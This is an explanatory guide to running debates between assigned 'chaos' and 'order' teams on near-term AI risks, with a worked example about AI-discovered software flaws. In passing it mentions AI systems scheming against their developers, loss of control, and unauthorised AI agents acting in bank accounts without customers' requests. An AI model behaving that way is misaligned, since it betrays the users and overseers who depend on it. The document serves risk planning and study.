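# Scenario planning with chaos and order teams for near-term AI risks

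## What is a debate between a chaos team and an order team?

A debate between a chaos team and an order team is a group exercise for thinking through one possible course of events involving AI. The group starts from a scenario, such as criminals using an AI system to shut down a country's payment networks. The chaos team argues that the events lead to disorder. The order team argues that institutions keep control or regain it after losing it for a while. Organisers assign the sides, so participants may have to argue for an outcome they think unlikely. The teams take turns under fixed rules, arguing over a single dated, checkable statement called the proposition, such as "ninety days after the attack, card payments in the country work as they did before". An adjudicator, either one person or a panel, decides which arguments stand. The debate produces a written record of the assumptions, weak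 points and open questions it revealed.

No published exercise or study appears to use the names "chaos team" and "order team" for two opposing sides. The nearest use of "chaos" is in *Catastrophe through chaos*, an online post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, but there it labels a story about how AI could go wrong, not a team. Anyone predicting how such a debate would go therefore has to reason from exercises that share some of its parts, and the results of those exercises apply to this method only by analogy.

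### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a description of events that could happen, which planners use to test plans, not to predict what will happen. Scenario planning means preparing for several possible futures instead of only the most likely one. A forecaster estimates the probability that something will happen by 2030, and people can judge the forecast when that year comes. A scenario planner asks whether a plan would still work if the event happened, which is useful to know even if it never does.

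The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a good example. For the first edition, in 2023, the office picked five important and highly uncertain questions about AI, such as how capable the systems would become and how far nations would cooperate. It gave each question two extreme answers, which makes 32 combinations. Staff removed the inconsistent combinations, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds job losses as a sixth question and again ends with five scenarios, but the office doesn't assign a likelihood to any of them.

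Two of those five stories illustrate the kind of disagreement a chaos team and an order team would have. AI progress slows in both, but security measures contain most of the harm in "Slow Burn", while in "Open Frontier" they struggle and AI still causes significant disruption. So the office thinks roughly the same level of technology could plausibly lead to either order or chaos, depending on factors such as who has access to the systems and how widely people use them.

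The office's scenarios also deliberately assume no policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against them. The scenarios would therefore be too gloomy as forecasts, and the office notes that better futures are possible with the right intervention. An order team has to supply the missing government response and defend it against a chaos team whose job is to doubt it.

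Scenario planning has military roots. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn worked for the US military at the RAND Corporation, where he wrote accounts of the future as if they were written by people living in it, and adopted the word "scenarios" for them. Gaston Berger developed a similar method in France at about the same time. Pierre Wack brought the technique into corporate planning at Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, and the oil shock two years later made it popular with other large companies. People who work on AI have since borrowed from both traditions. The government scenario set descends from the corporate one, while Intelligence Rising, the role-playing game behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), is closer to military war games.

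### What counts as near-term AI risk

Near-term AI risk is harm that AI systems existing now, or expected within about five years, could cause or make worse. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control over a system. The systemic risks the report examines are upheaval in the labour market and damage to human autonomy. Some of these harms are already occurring, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

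Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also chose a horizon of about five years when it proposed a standing group for scenario analysis in AI safety. One of its six scenarios is a "warning shot", such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, that abruptly changes what politicians are willing to do. In another, the US government becomes unable to regulate advanced AI seriously, perhaps because of a scandal or polarisation. A third begins with strong evidence that human-level AI will arrive within a year. Most of the six are political or geopolitical events, and two teams could debate several of them without first agreeing on how capable AI is.

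The teams cannot ignore the technology altogether, because its progress is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues think progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* covers a similar range, with four scenarios running from stalled to accelerated development. If organisers leave the level of AI capability open, the teams will probably spend their time arguing about the speed of progress. It makes more sense to fix that level in the scenario and let the teams argue about what society does with the technology.

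### The case for scenarios where forecasts disagree

Convergence Analysis, a group that researches AI governance, argues for scenario planning largely because forecasts of AI are unreliable. It first cites a large survey by Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers gave very different answers to many of the same questions, so only a limited number of them could be near the truth. Their answers also changed with the wording of the question, so the survey team warned against treating even the averages as an accurate guide.

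Professional forecasters like to begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, but there are no earlier transitions to a world with transformative AI to count. Convergence Analysis cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found that the site's AI forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic assessed Metaculus more favourably, though they also found AI questions intrinsically harder than many others. Convergence Analysis gives a Brier score of 0.207 for the site's yes-or-no predictions, a small improvement on the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent to everything. The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability forecast and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better.

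The Forecasting Research Institute had domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, debate existential risks for months, but their estimates on AI did not converge.

Convergence Analysis concludes that planners should stop waiting for an agreed forecast and check their strategies against several futures. This is reasonable, with two qualifications. First, the tournament evidence dates from 2019, and poor forecasts then do not prove that all forecasts of AI are poor now. Second, planners still need probabilities. Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so choosing a strategy requires judging which scenarios are likelier. It therefore presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, useful partly for finding the right questions to forecast.

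People can also consider only a limited number of futures in practice. Convergence Analysis cites a study by Hua and Belfield of how European competition law would hold up under different paths of AI development. Their variables allowed 486 combinations, so they examined most variables one at a time. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 variables, which can combine in more than 15 million ways, and used a survey of experts and a computer method to reduce them to four scenarios. This number is manageable, but the method again relies on experts' forecasts, so the four scenarios predict the future only as well as those experts do.

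A debate between a chaos team and an order team considers only one scenario, which lets people with incompatible forecasts take part on equal terms. Someone who expects human-level AI next year and someone who expects it in 2045 can both argue about whether a bank regulator would cope with a particular attack. But a single debate is only one part of scenario planning, which Convergence Analysis describes as evaluating a strategy across several futures. A group that ran only one debate could end up well prepared for the wrong scenario.

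### Arguing for an outcome, playing an actor, attacking a plan

People easily confuse this kind of debate with two better-known exercises. One is the tabletop exercise, in which participants play actors and decide how to respond to an unfolding event. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* is an example. The game, which the AI Futures Project built, opens in January 2028, just after a leading American company has made an AI that works like a remote employee. One participant plays the US government, another plays China, and others play the company's leadership, its safety team or the press. They work forward month by month, each pursuing what their actor would want, and their moves together determine the ending. In the debate, each team starts with an ending it has to defend and looks for the chain of events that would lead there.

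A red team is a group told to attack a plan, system or assumption on behalf of its owner. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026), red teaming typically means individuals or teams rigorously challenging an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions so that someone can make a better-informed decision. A chaos team's task is harder in one respect. A red team has done useful work once it finds a flaw in the plan, but a chaos team must also show that nobody fixes the flaw in time and that the damage spreads, while an opposing team argues the contrary. Red teaming is closer to devil's advocacy, in which someone criticises a proposal without having to offer an alternative, while the debate is closer to dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a full counter-plan built on opposite assumptions.

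NATO acknowledges in its wargaming handbook that scenario-based discussions, red teaming, exercises and other related disciplines overlap to some extent. The choice between them still matters because they are good for different things. Rethink Priorities wanted simulation exercises alongside written scenario analysis partly to test how well leaders work under pressure, and partly to build trust between organisations that might have to handle a crisis together. An hour-long debate with assigned sides is unlikely to help much with either goal.

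### The nearest relatives

Two AI events come closest to this format, but each lacks an essential part of it. One is a community session on AI policy at the Brisbane Square Library, whose organisers chose a "builder/breaker" method. Participants were to propose policies that might improve humanity's chances of getting through the most dangerous period of AI development, then try to find flaws in them, and then try to fix those flaws. The organisers set aside an hour for a broad first round and another for a deeper second one.

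The builder/breaker method has the attack and the answer that a debate needs, but it tests whether a policy can survive criticism, and the group is free to change the policy until it does. In a debate between chaos and order, the proposition stays the same, and the order team may not rewrite it halfway through. The builder/breaker method also doesn't require two permanent sides, since the same people can build, break and repair.

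The available findings from this kind of build-and-break exercise come from violet teaming, a closely related method. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop on AI for biosurveillance, the monitoring of people and environments for dangerous microbes. Groups of four or five experts took part in three sessions of about an hour. In the first, they acted as advisers to the US Department of Defense and proposed an AI capability worth having. In the second, they played a well-funded group planning a biological attack and looked for ways to misuse that capability. In the third, they played government officials who had to put it into service despite the problems they had found.

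In the middle session, the groups found that the AI capabilities they were considering made an attacker's work slower and more complicated than simpler methods would. This was a surprise, because public discussion at the time centred on the fear that AI tools would help people design worse pathogens. The groups saw more danger in an attacker who corrupts the system's data, sets off a wave of false alarms and hides a real attack behind it. Batalis and colleagues also noticed that participants engaged more fully in the misuse session because they knew a repair session was coming.

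These are the organisers' observations of a single pilot, so they show what can happen but not how often. They suggest that a specific scenario can move people away from a stock fear, which is encouraging for any format that examines one scenario in depth. The point about repair is less encouraging for a two-sided debate, because an order team is supposed to defend its institutions and may be slow to admit a weakness that a violet-teaming group would have volunteered.

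The build-then-attack format has also been used outside AI. In technology games at DRDC, Canada's defence research agency, two teams invented futuristic systems for the armed forces and then tested them against a red team.

The other event, Baran-Chong and colleagues' *Boom, Bloom, or Doom*, has teams, but they don't compete against each other. In this workshop on what an AI-powered future might look like in ten years, participants register for one of three "scenario tribes". The Boom tribe works from a vision of abundance, the Bloom tribe from Ray Kurzweil's idea of humans merging with machines, and the Doom tribe from the civilisation-level catastrophe that Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of. With a facilitator's help, each tribe works out what society, the economy and the individual look like in its future, makes AI-generated images or slides, and presents the result to everyone else.

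Participants in this workshop choose which future to describe, whereas organisers assign a chaos or order team its side. The tribes also start from different premises, so Boom and Doom can each tell a consistent story without contradicting the other about a fact. The workshop looks ten years ahead, about twice the usual near-term horizon. Its programme never requires one tribe to answer another's objections. The workshop is a good way to get three vivid pictures of the future, but it has no procedure for finding out which steps in them the tribes couldn't defend if questioned.

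Some debates assign sides without using a scenario. At SUNY Cortland's *Debate and Deliberate* (2026), a workshop on AI and careers, the organiser assigned five of the ten participants to come up with arguments against using AI in the workplace. Students can argue that question well, but it doesn't include a date or a course of events, so later events could not show which side was right.

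## What do "chaos" and "order" mean when the subject is AI?

Within two weeks in November 2026, Microsoft's services failed around the world, US regulators grounded flights, and a fault hit customers of Chase bank. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that most of these failures appear to have come from companies and government trying to secure their systems against future cyberattacks. A chaos team could cite the failures as evidence that society can't cope with AI-assisted hacking, while an order team could cite them as evidence that institutions were repairing their systems before the worst attacks arrived. Unless the group has agreed what "chaos" and "order" mean, both teams are right and the adjudicator has no basis for choosing between them.

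Informed people's best case for AI can also include disruption that many others would call chaos. VandeHei and Allen spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, and the best case they heard was regular, random outages, with an occasional day without bank access or air travel.

### What chaos could mean

Chaos could mean many small harms at once. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a single decisive AI disaster with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a modest shock brings them down. The paper is about the collapse of civilisation. A debate about the next five years doesn't need to go that far, and the mechanism also works on a smaller scale. A hospital already coping with faked phone calls, a data theft and a staff shortage might fail because of a minor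 software fault. A chaos team arguing this way has to show that each harm makes the next one harder to absorb, not just that many harms happen in the same month.

Chaos could also mean that institutions stop coordinating. After an attack, a cybersecurity agency might tell banks to stay offline while the finance ministry orders them to reopen. Each would be doing its job, but people still couldn't pay for groceries.

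Chaos could also mean a shock that moves faster than the response to it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes failures that spread between connected systems faster than people can react. In *Chain-reaction chaos threatens to unleash new risks on the world*, VandeHei (2026) similarly fears that one shock could set off others. One of VandeHei's examples is from October 2026, when flaws that AI had detected in PHP, the code behind millions of websites, knocked government sites offline worldwide. The US National Security Agency warned organisations to install the fixes immediately or go offline. VandeHei relies heavily on conversations with chief executives, government insiders and investors, so the article is better evidence of what insiders fear than of how likely it is. A debate could still examine whether a failure spreads faster than anyone can contain it.

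A chaos team should say which of these it is arguing for, because evidence for one may not support another. For example, people can coordinate a response well even when an attack is very fast, and without a sudden shock, institutions can still gradually become unable to act.

### What order could mean

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) sorts resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Absorbing a cyberattack means isolating the infected systems while backups keep critical operations running. Recovering from one means rebuilding the damaged systems, for instance from offline copies, without paying a ransom.

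An order team could be defending continuity, meaning card payments never stop, or recovery, meaning they stop and come back. Continuity is much harder to defend. If the organisers don't choose between them, both teams will claim to have won after a two-day outage.

Recovery may replace the old system rather than restore it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how well a country could withstand AI-related harm. It points to a tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adapting, which may require replacing it. If a country's banks abandoned a damaged payment network for a sturdier one, they wouldn't have restored the old order, but customers could still make payments. It makes sense to define order by what people can do, not by which institution or machine lets them do it.

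The aftermath of Hurricane Sandy in New York in 2012, an example Bengio and colleagues use, supports this. Airports reopened relatively quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work, so flights still ran late. An observer checking the airports would have reported recovery sooner than a passenger would.

Order could also mean central control. If order meant only the absence of disturbance, the order team could win almost any debate by proposing a curfew or permanent surveillance. The group would do better to treat control as one way of keeping order and to examine its drawbacks separately.

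That leaves a workable pair of definitions:

- **Chaos:** a named function that people depend on falls below a stated level and is still below it on a stated date.
- **Order:** the function stays above that level throughout, or is back above it by that date.

The chaos team can then argue that the function fails through small harms, failed coordination or fast shocks. The precise wording of the proposition is a separate task, but it has to specify a level of function. When Gandhi and colleagues tried their indicators on Australia, they struggled to tell whether the country's resilience was adequate because they had neither a defined ideal nor comparable scores for other countries.

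### Catastrophe without one clear cause

Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through chaos* (2025) is mainly about failed coordination. Hobbhahn used to expect AI to go wrong in a more definite way, with a prominent early role for AI systems that scheme against their developers. People can work on the cause of that kind of failure, for example by getting better at detecting deception. In the newer scenario, everyone behaves plausibly given their incentives, uncertainty and time pressure, but the result is still an irreversible catastrophe. Hobbhahn likens the mood to Cold War tension combined with the messy beginning of the First World War.

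The pressure starts with a gap in developers' ability to align AI, meaning to make it reliably do what people intend. They can align transformative AI, which is powerful enough to change the whole economy, well enough to gain a major strategic advantage from it. They don't know how to do the same for superintelligence, which follows within six months to three years. Human decisions can still matter in that time, but people may make them badly because they have to act quickly.

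Competition then makes it hard for anyone to stop. At least three companies are within six months of one another, and they need to keep investors happy so that they can pay for the next round of computing power. Governments want the economic benefits, and armed forces fear that a rival will get there first. Everyone blames someone else for having to race. At about the same time, five dangers become serious: war between states, large-scale misuse, a company too powerful to govern, a country with a decisive lead, and an AI that nobody controls.

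Hobbhahn's post describes a median scenario for catastrophe, not for the future as a whole, and Hobbhahn thinks AI development could plausibly go very well. Hobbhahn presents the scenario as a personal view, does not claim it is new, and does not specify exactly how the catastrophe happens. Hobbhahn finds this lack of detail unsatisfying, because it is hard to prepare without knowing which danger will come first.

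"Something will go wrong" is almost impossible to refute, so a chaos team borrowing from Hobbhahn should pick one danger and say who makes which bad decision, and when. The order team can attack Hobbhahn's assumptions that the United States passes no major law on the safety of the most advanced models, that no leading company voluntarily pauses, and that governments have no detailed plan for superintelligence. If one of these is false, the catastrophe becomes less likely, though with five dangers growing at once, the order team would probably need more than one to be false.

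A debate about near-term risks can take the idea of coordination failure from superintelligence scenarios without assuming superintelligence. For example, banks and regulators could hinder each other's responses to an attack that uses existing AI.

### Remedies that make other futures worse

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, came to a similar view in a July 2026 essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Barak lists several ways AI could turn out very badly, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a few people seizing power, and a global shift towards authoritarian countries. The last on his list is the "hot mess", in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single event or cause. Barak expects AI to go well on balance, but guesses that if it goes badly, it will be in this way.

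In one example from the essay, people blame AI for large job losses, and public opinion turns against it. Data centre construction slows, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and blocks the general release of all new models, so only the AI companies and the national security agencies use the best ones. Rumours spread about what these hidden systems can do. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

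An order team might propose the government's restriction after a terrorist attack, yet in Barak's example it helps set off an arms race. Barak describes the difficulty as an axis from control to distribution. Governments that fear misuse are pushed towards control, such as limiting who can use the strongest models or publish research about them. Fear of concentrated power pushes them towards distribution, meaning wide access and more openness about how governments and companies use AI. A measure that eases one fear can aggravate the other. Even a pause in AI development, which might give safety research time to catch up, could entrench the leading companies or require inspections so intrusive that they concentrate power themselves.

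Barak thinks neither extreme is likely to work, but leans towards distribution and favours narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. Readers may want to discount this a little because OpenAI, where Barak works, sells access to its models, although Barak stresses that the opinions are personal. The trade-off exists either way, so an order team should have to say who gains power from any restriction it relies on, and a chaos team that blames restrictions should have to say what attackers would do without them.

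### Disorder without a culprit

Researchers use the term structural risk for harm that comes from the way AI and society affect each other. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) includes chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power under this term, and divides structural risk into three kinds. In the first, social pressures make an AI system dangerous, as when competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly. In the second, an AI system changes society, as when recommendation algorithms push people towards more extreme content. In the third, these two effects reinforce each other in a loop.

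An AI race is a self-reinforcing loop. Companies hurry because their competitors are hurrying. A government worried about a rival state puts more money into AI, which gives the companies further reason to hurry, and the rival responds in kind. Everyone involved has a defensible reason for the next step, but safety testing suffers. Kilian traces these loops to trust, power and incentives. For example, the less two states trust each other, the stronger their incentive to deploy a military system early.

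Disorder of this kind can also arise in minutes. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, the US stock market fell by about a thousand points, partly because automated trading systems misread signals. The crash did not require an attack on the market or a program designed to cause it.

The idea of structural risk can become so broad that a chaos team could blame "the system" for anything. Kilian acknowledges that structural risks are hard to separate from others, and that some researchers think most AI risks are structural. To avoid such vague explanations, the chaos team should describe the loop one step at a time, so that the order team can look for a step where someone has both the power and a reason to stop.

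Some evidence also counts against treating stories without a culprit as the worst. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) asked people with varying expertise in AI risk to rate possible developments. Structural risk scored 58 out of 100 for impact as the dominant risk from advanced AI, below misuse at 71 and failures at 68. The ranking is weak evidence because only 42 people completed the impact survey and the ratings are now four years old. A chaos team should still have to argue for a structural story rather than assume it.

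Kilian has also proposed an index of structural pressure, covering how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces build it into their work, how policy responds, and how dependent people become on AI. The index would track only the conditions that make trouble more likely, so it would be more useful for setting up a scenario than for judging its outcome.

### Is it a false choice?

The main objection to setting chaos against order is that order can be oppressive, while disorder can be harmless or even useful.

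Barak describes one kind of oppressive order, in which AI systems do the work of tax officials. The tax office would run smoothly, and the systems would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. Bengio and colleagues also warn that AI systems could enable surveillance and social control by helping a government analyse vast amounts of data.

Kilian explains useful disorder with Nassim Taleb's idea of "antifragile" systems, which improve because of shocks. A short outage that exposes a hospital's broken backups might save it from a much worse one. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) also see value in everyday friction. Differences in knowledge and personality slow a group down, but the friction helps it notice problems and change course. A swarm of AI agents, by contrast, might finish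 a harmful project without anyone objecting.

Chaos and order can be defined by whether a named function, such as card payments, stays above a set level or recovers in time. Under this definition, a harmless disturbance doesn't count as chaos, because the function never falls below its level. A shock that leads to a better system counts as order if the function is back in time. But the order team would also win in a police state where card payments work.

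The group's second question should therefore be who bears the burden. Simons and colleagues warn that talk of "resilience" can pass responsibility to people downstream, who are then expected to adjust to technology that others chose to release. Companies that deploy AI agents decide how much the agents may do by default and which safeguards to include, and other people live with the results. Barak points out that software security already has this problem, since a bug costs its developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then the losses often fall on other people.

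The two questions form the axes of a grid that sorts invented endings to a single scenario. Published AI scenario sets sometimes use two axes to sort different futures instead. "Decision-makers" are the people and organisations whose choices created the danger or shaped the response, and "cost" includes lost access and lost rights as well as money.

| | Decision-makers bear most of the cost | People with no say bear most of the cost |
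|---|---|---|
| **Order:** the function works on the stated date | Unauthorised AI agents get into bank accounts. The banks shut them out, keep the accounts open and repay every loss. | After an AI-assisted attack, a government restores card payments by having an AI system monitor every purchase and freeze suspicious accounts. Innocent people lose access to their money. |
| **Chaos:** the function is still below its level on that date | An AI company runs out of money and its coding assistant stays offline. Customers switch to rivals, while shareholders and lenders take most of the loss. | Rushed repairs against AI-assisted hacking keep failing, and airlines can't run a normal schedule for months. Passengers and airport workers bear most of the cost. |

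Two of these endings are based on real events or worries. VandeHei reported in October 2026 that major banks had found unauthorised AI agents inside customer accounts, some trying to take actions the customers had not requested. VandeHei also thinks the AI investment boom may partly collapse. Large technology companies are borrowing to pay for it, and they invest in, sell to and buy from one another, so the losses might spread beyond shareholders and lenders. A chaos team could use this to argue that a company's failure belongs in the right-hand column.

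The columns are harder to judge than the rows. An adjudicator can count frozen accounts and unpaid claims, but loss of privacy is difficult to count, and most real outcomes would involve losses in both columns. Choosing the function is also political. Gandhi and colleagues say that their own framework is not fully neutral, and they would like representative bodies to help develop it. A group that measures only card payments will miss much of what people fear about an orderly future under AI. If rights matter most to the group, it can name one as the function, such as the right to a hearing before a judge within a month for anyone whose account an AI system freezes.

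## How is such a debate run, step by step?

The protocol below takes four hours, including a ten-minute break, and suits about twelve people: two teams of four, three adjudicators, and a facilitator who keeps time. The order and timings are suggestions, but some steps come from real exercises. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) is an Australian government guide to running one-hour tabletop exercises, in which a small team deals with a problem such as a chatbot that misleads customers. Batalis and colleagues had the same experts take three roles in turn at their violet-teaming workshop. Participants at another workshop wrote scenarios about the path to superintelligence, then revised them in groups of three.

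| Step | Minutes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Write the proposition | 25 | Suggestion |
| Record private forecasts | 10 | Adapted from the scenario-writing workshop |
| Assign sides at random | 5 | Suggestion, with the mix of expertise taken from Batalis and colleagues |
| Prepare cases | 35 | Suggestion, with silent writing taken from the scenario-writing workshop |
| Open | 20 | Suggestion |
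| Cross-examine | 30 | Suggestion, with the follow-up questions taken from the National AI Centre |
| Break | 10 | |
| Introduce an inject | 20 | National AI Centre |
| Swap sides | 30 | Suggestion, with a near relative in Batalis and colleagues |
| Adjudicate | 25 | Suggestion, with grades adapted from a red-teaming template |
| Forecast again | 10 | Suggestion |
| Write up | 20 | Adapted from the National AI Centre |

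A fictional debate illustrates the steps. Its participants, forecasts and inject are invented, but the figures on software flaws up to November 2026 are real.

The example concerns AI systems that find security flaws in software. A public register called CVE gives each known flaw a number. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, reported that more than 100,000 new flaws had appeared since January, over twice the total for 2025. According to VulnCheck, an American security company that tracks flaws, researchers found most of them with the help of AI. A software maker who learns of a flaw can repair it, but an attacker who learns of it first can exploit it. In the scenario, AI helps people find twice as many flaws in 2027 as in 2026. The teams debate whether defenders keep up.

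### Writing the proposition

"AI will make software less safe" is a poor proposition, because two teams could argue about it all morning without disagreeing about a single event. A good one contains a measure, a level, a date and a source that a stranger could look up afterwards. The organisers bring a draft and the group spends 25 minutes trying to break it. In the example, the group settles on this:

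> The number of flaws that VulnCheck lists as newly exploited during 2027 will be more than 2 per cent of the number of new flaws in the CVE register that year.

The chaos team will argue that this is true, and the order team that it is false. The percentage is a proxy for the function people depend on, that software makers and users close holes before attackers get through them. It is imperfect, since one exploited flaw in hospital software can do more harm than fifty in obscure programs, but anyone can check it. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the share for 2026 at about 1.4 per cent, or 1,363 exploited flaws by mid-November, so 2 per cent would be a clear deterioration.

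The proposition has to name its source because the available counts differ. Counts of new flaws are close, with VulnCheck at 100,222 on 13 November and the tracking site CVE.ICU at 97,664 the next morning, but counts of exploited flaws differ widely. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, up from 127 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's figure is several times higher, even allowing for the extra months it covers. If the proposition said only "exploited flaws", each team could pick the catalogue that suited it.

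The choice of measure matters even more. Suppose 200,000 flaws appear in 2027 and attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of them. That would be 2,800 exploited flaws, about twice as many as in 2026, but the order team would still win on the share exploited. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock shows new flaws and exploited flaws side by side but deliberately omits the ratio, because the CVE register has grown partly as a result of more organisations being allowed to issue CVE numbers. That growth lowers the share of exploited flaws even if software is no safer.

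A group could reasonably prefer the count for this reason. The fictional group keeps the share because the count would rise with the number of flaws even if defenders performed as well as before. It agrees to record the count too.

Participants should argue about the wording and the measure before anyone is assigned a side. People who don't yet know which side they will argue have little reason to bias the wording, and objections to the measure are much more useful then than after a team has started losing.

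### Private forecasts, then random sides

Each participant now privately writes down a probability that the proposition will turn out true. This stops people from copying the most senior person in the room or deciding afterwards that they had expected the result. If all the forecasts are below 5 per cent, or all are above 95, one team faces a hopeless task, and the facilitator should change the level and ask again.

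Participants in the scenario-writing workshop discussed questions such as when they would expect superintelligence if someone's scenario came true up to a certain stage. Another group that later ran a modified version dropped the estimates of superintelligence and doom and added forecasts on seven AI benchmarks, but afterwards thought that about three would have been enough. For a half-day debate, forecasts on the proposition and one or two related numbers are plenty.

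For those related numbers, a range is more informative than a best guess. Early in 2026, the security association FIRST published a forecast of how many flaws the year would bring. Its forecaster told Computer Weekly that the number should be closer to 60,000, but that there was a 10 per cent chance of more than 118,000. By mid-November the total was about 100,000. A forecast of only "60,000" would look wrong, but the full forecast shows that FIRST had taken a much larger number seriously.

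The facilitator then assigns the sides. If people chose for themselves, the optimists would gather on one team, and each team would hear only arguments its members already believed. Random assignment could still put every security engineer on the same side, so it makes sense to pair people with similar jobs and toss a coin within each pair. Batalis and colleagues also tried to balance expertise, though without a coin toss, by giving each group at least one expert each in the application, the technology, policy and security.

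At this point the facilitator should also announce that the teams will swap sides later. A team that expects to argue the other case may be less likely to hide what it knows. The violet-teaming groups were more open because a repair session was coming, though nobody has tested whether expecting to swap sides has a similar effect in a debate.

### Preparing and opening the cases

Both teams receive the same two pages of evidence, so the result depends less on who can search the web faster. Organisers can follow the National AI Centre, which sends out background reading beforehand but shows participants the scenario only on the day, to imitate real conditions.

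For the first ten minutes of preparation, each member silently writes a short chain of events that ends with their team being right. Otherwise, the first confident speaker tends to set the team's case. Participants in the scenario-writing workshop generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, which is a reason not to cut it short. The team then chooses its three best arguments. For each, it writes down the evidence, the people or institutions who would have to act, and a fact that would make the team give the argument up.

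Each team then speaks for ten minutes without interruption, so that the other team hears the whole case before responding. The chaos team goes first because it claims that something will change.

In the example, the chaos team starts with the number of exploited flaws. Attackers have exploited about 1,400 in 2026, against fewer than 700 a year earlier if they exploited the same share of flaws then. According to Cornelißen, the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

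The chaos team's last argument is that repairs lag behind the discovery of flaws. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs a programme called Project Glasswing in which its strongest models search important software for flaws, and it keeps a public ledger of some of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an article in Infosecurity Magazine, reports VulnCheck's analysis of that ledger. After seven months, Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source software.

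The order team starts by pointing out that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of known flaws, even though the number of known flaws has more than doubled. Flaws found by AI look no more dangerous than others. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had used about one in a hundred AI-discovered flaws, and that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping researchers find flaws more than it was helping attackers exploit them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 registered flaws whose discovery was attributable to Anthropic.

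The order team also has to name an institution that will act, and it names CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Since June 2026, CISA has required federal agencies to decide how urgently to repair a flaw based on whether outsiders can reach the system from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to repair the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. The chaos team is sure to object that the rule doesn't bind anyone outside the federal government.

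### What the chaos team may not describe

The chaos team argues about consequences and failing institutions but never explains how to carry out an attack. In the example, it may say that criminals exploit a flaw in widely used file-transfer software, that two volunteers maintain the program, and that hospitals wait nine weeks for a repair, but not what the flaw is, how to find one like it, or how to turn it into a working attack.

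One reason for the rule is that such details can help attackers quickly. The security company CrowdStrike observed that, among attacks for which someone had published code demonstrating the attack, 88 per cent began within 48 hours of the code's publication. Greig reports that Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches, announcements and demonstration code into usable attacks. Although participants in a policy workshop are unlikely to invent anything that professional criminals don't know, the debate produces a written record, people forward such records, and there may be nobody in the room who can judge which details are harmless.

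The details would also add little to the debate. The proposition is about whether people repair flaws in time, which depends on staffing, money, authority and attention. The National AI Centre tells facilitators to steer discussion away from how the AI works and back to governance, accountability and decisions, because its exercises are not meant to solve technical problems. In a debate, a long technical exchange would also exclude everyone except the two or three specialists.

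Under this rule, the chaos team doesn't have to explain how an attack works, so it could assume an impossible one and the order team couldn't expose it. The organisers should therefore decide beforehand what attackers can do, preferably with a security specialist, and write it into the scenario. The teams take that as given and debate only what happens after the attack succeeds. If a speaker starts describing methods anyway, the facilitator interrupts and keeps the details out of the notes.

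### Cross-examination

Each team now questions the other for fifteen minutes. The questioners may only ask, and the other side must answer briefly or admit that it doesn't know. This prevents the usual failure of panel discussions, in which each side repeats its own points and ignores the other's. The National AI Centre has a good model for the questions. If someone says "we would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it, and where the organisation has recorded it.

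The order team first asks where "fewer than 700" comes from and finds that it was calculated as 1.4 per cent of the 48,150 new flaws CVE.ICU counted in 2025, which is 674. VulnCheck's own count for 2025, in a report covered by CyberScoop, was lower, at 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000, or about 1 per cent.

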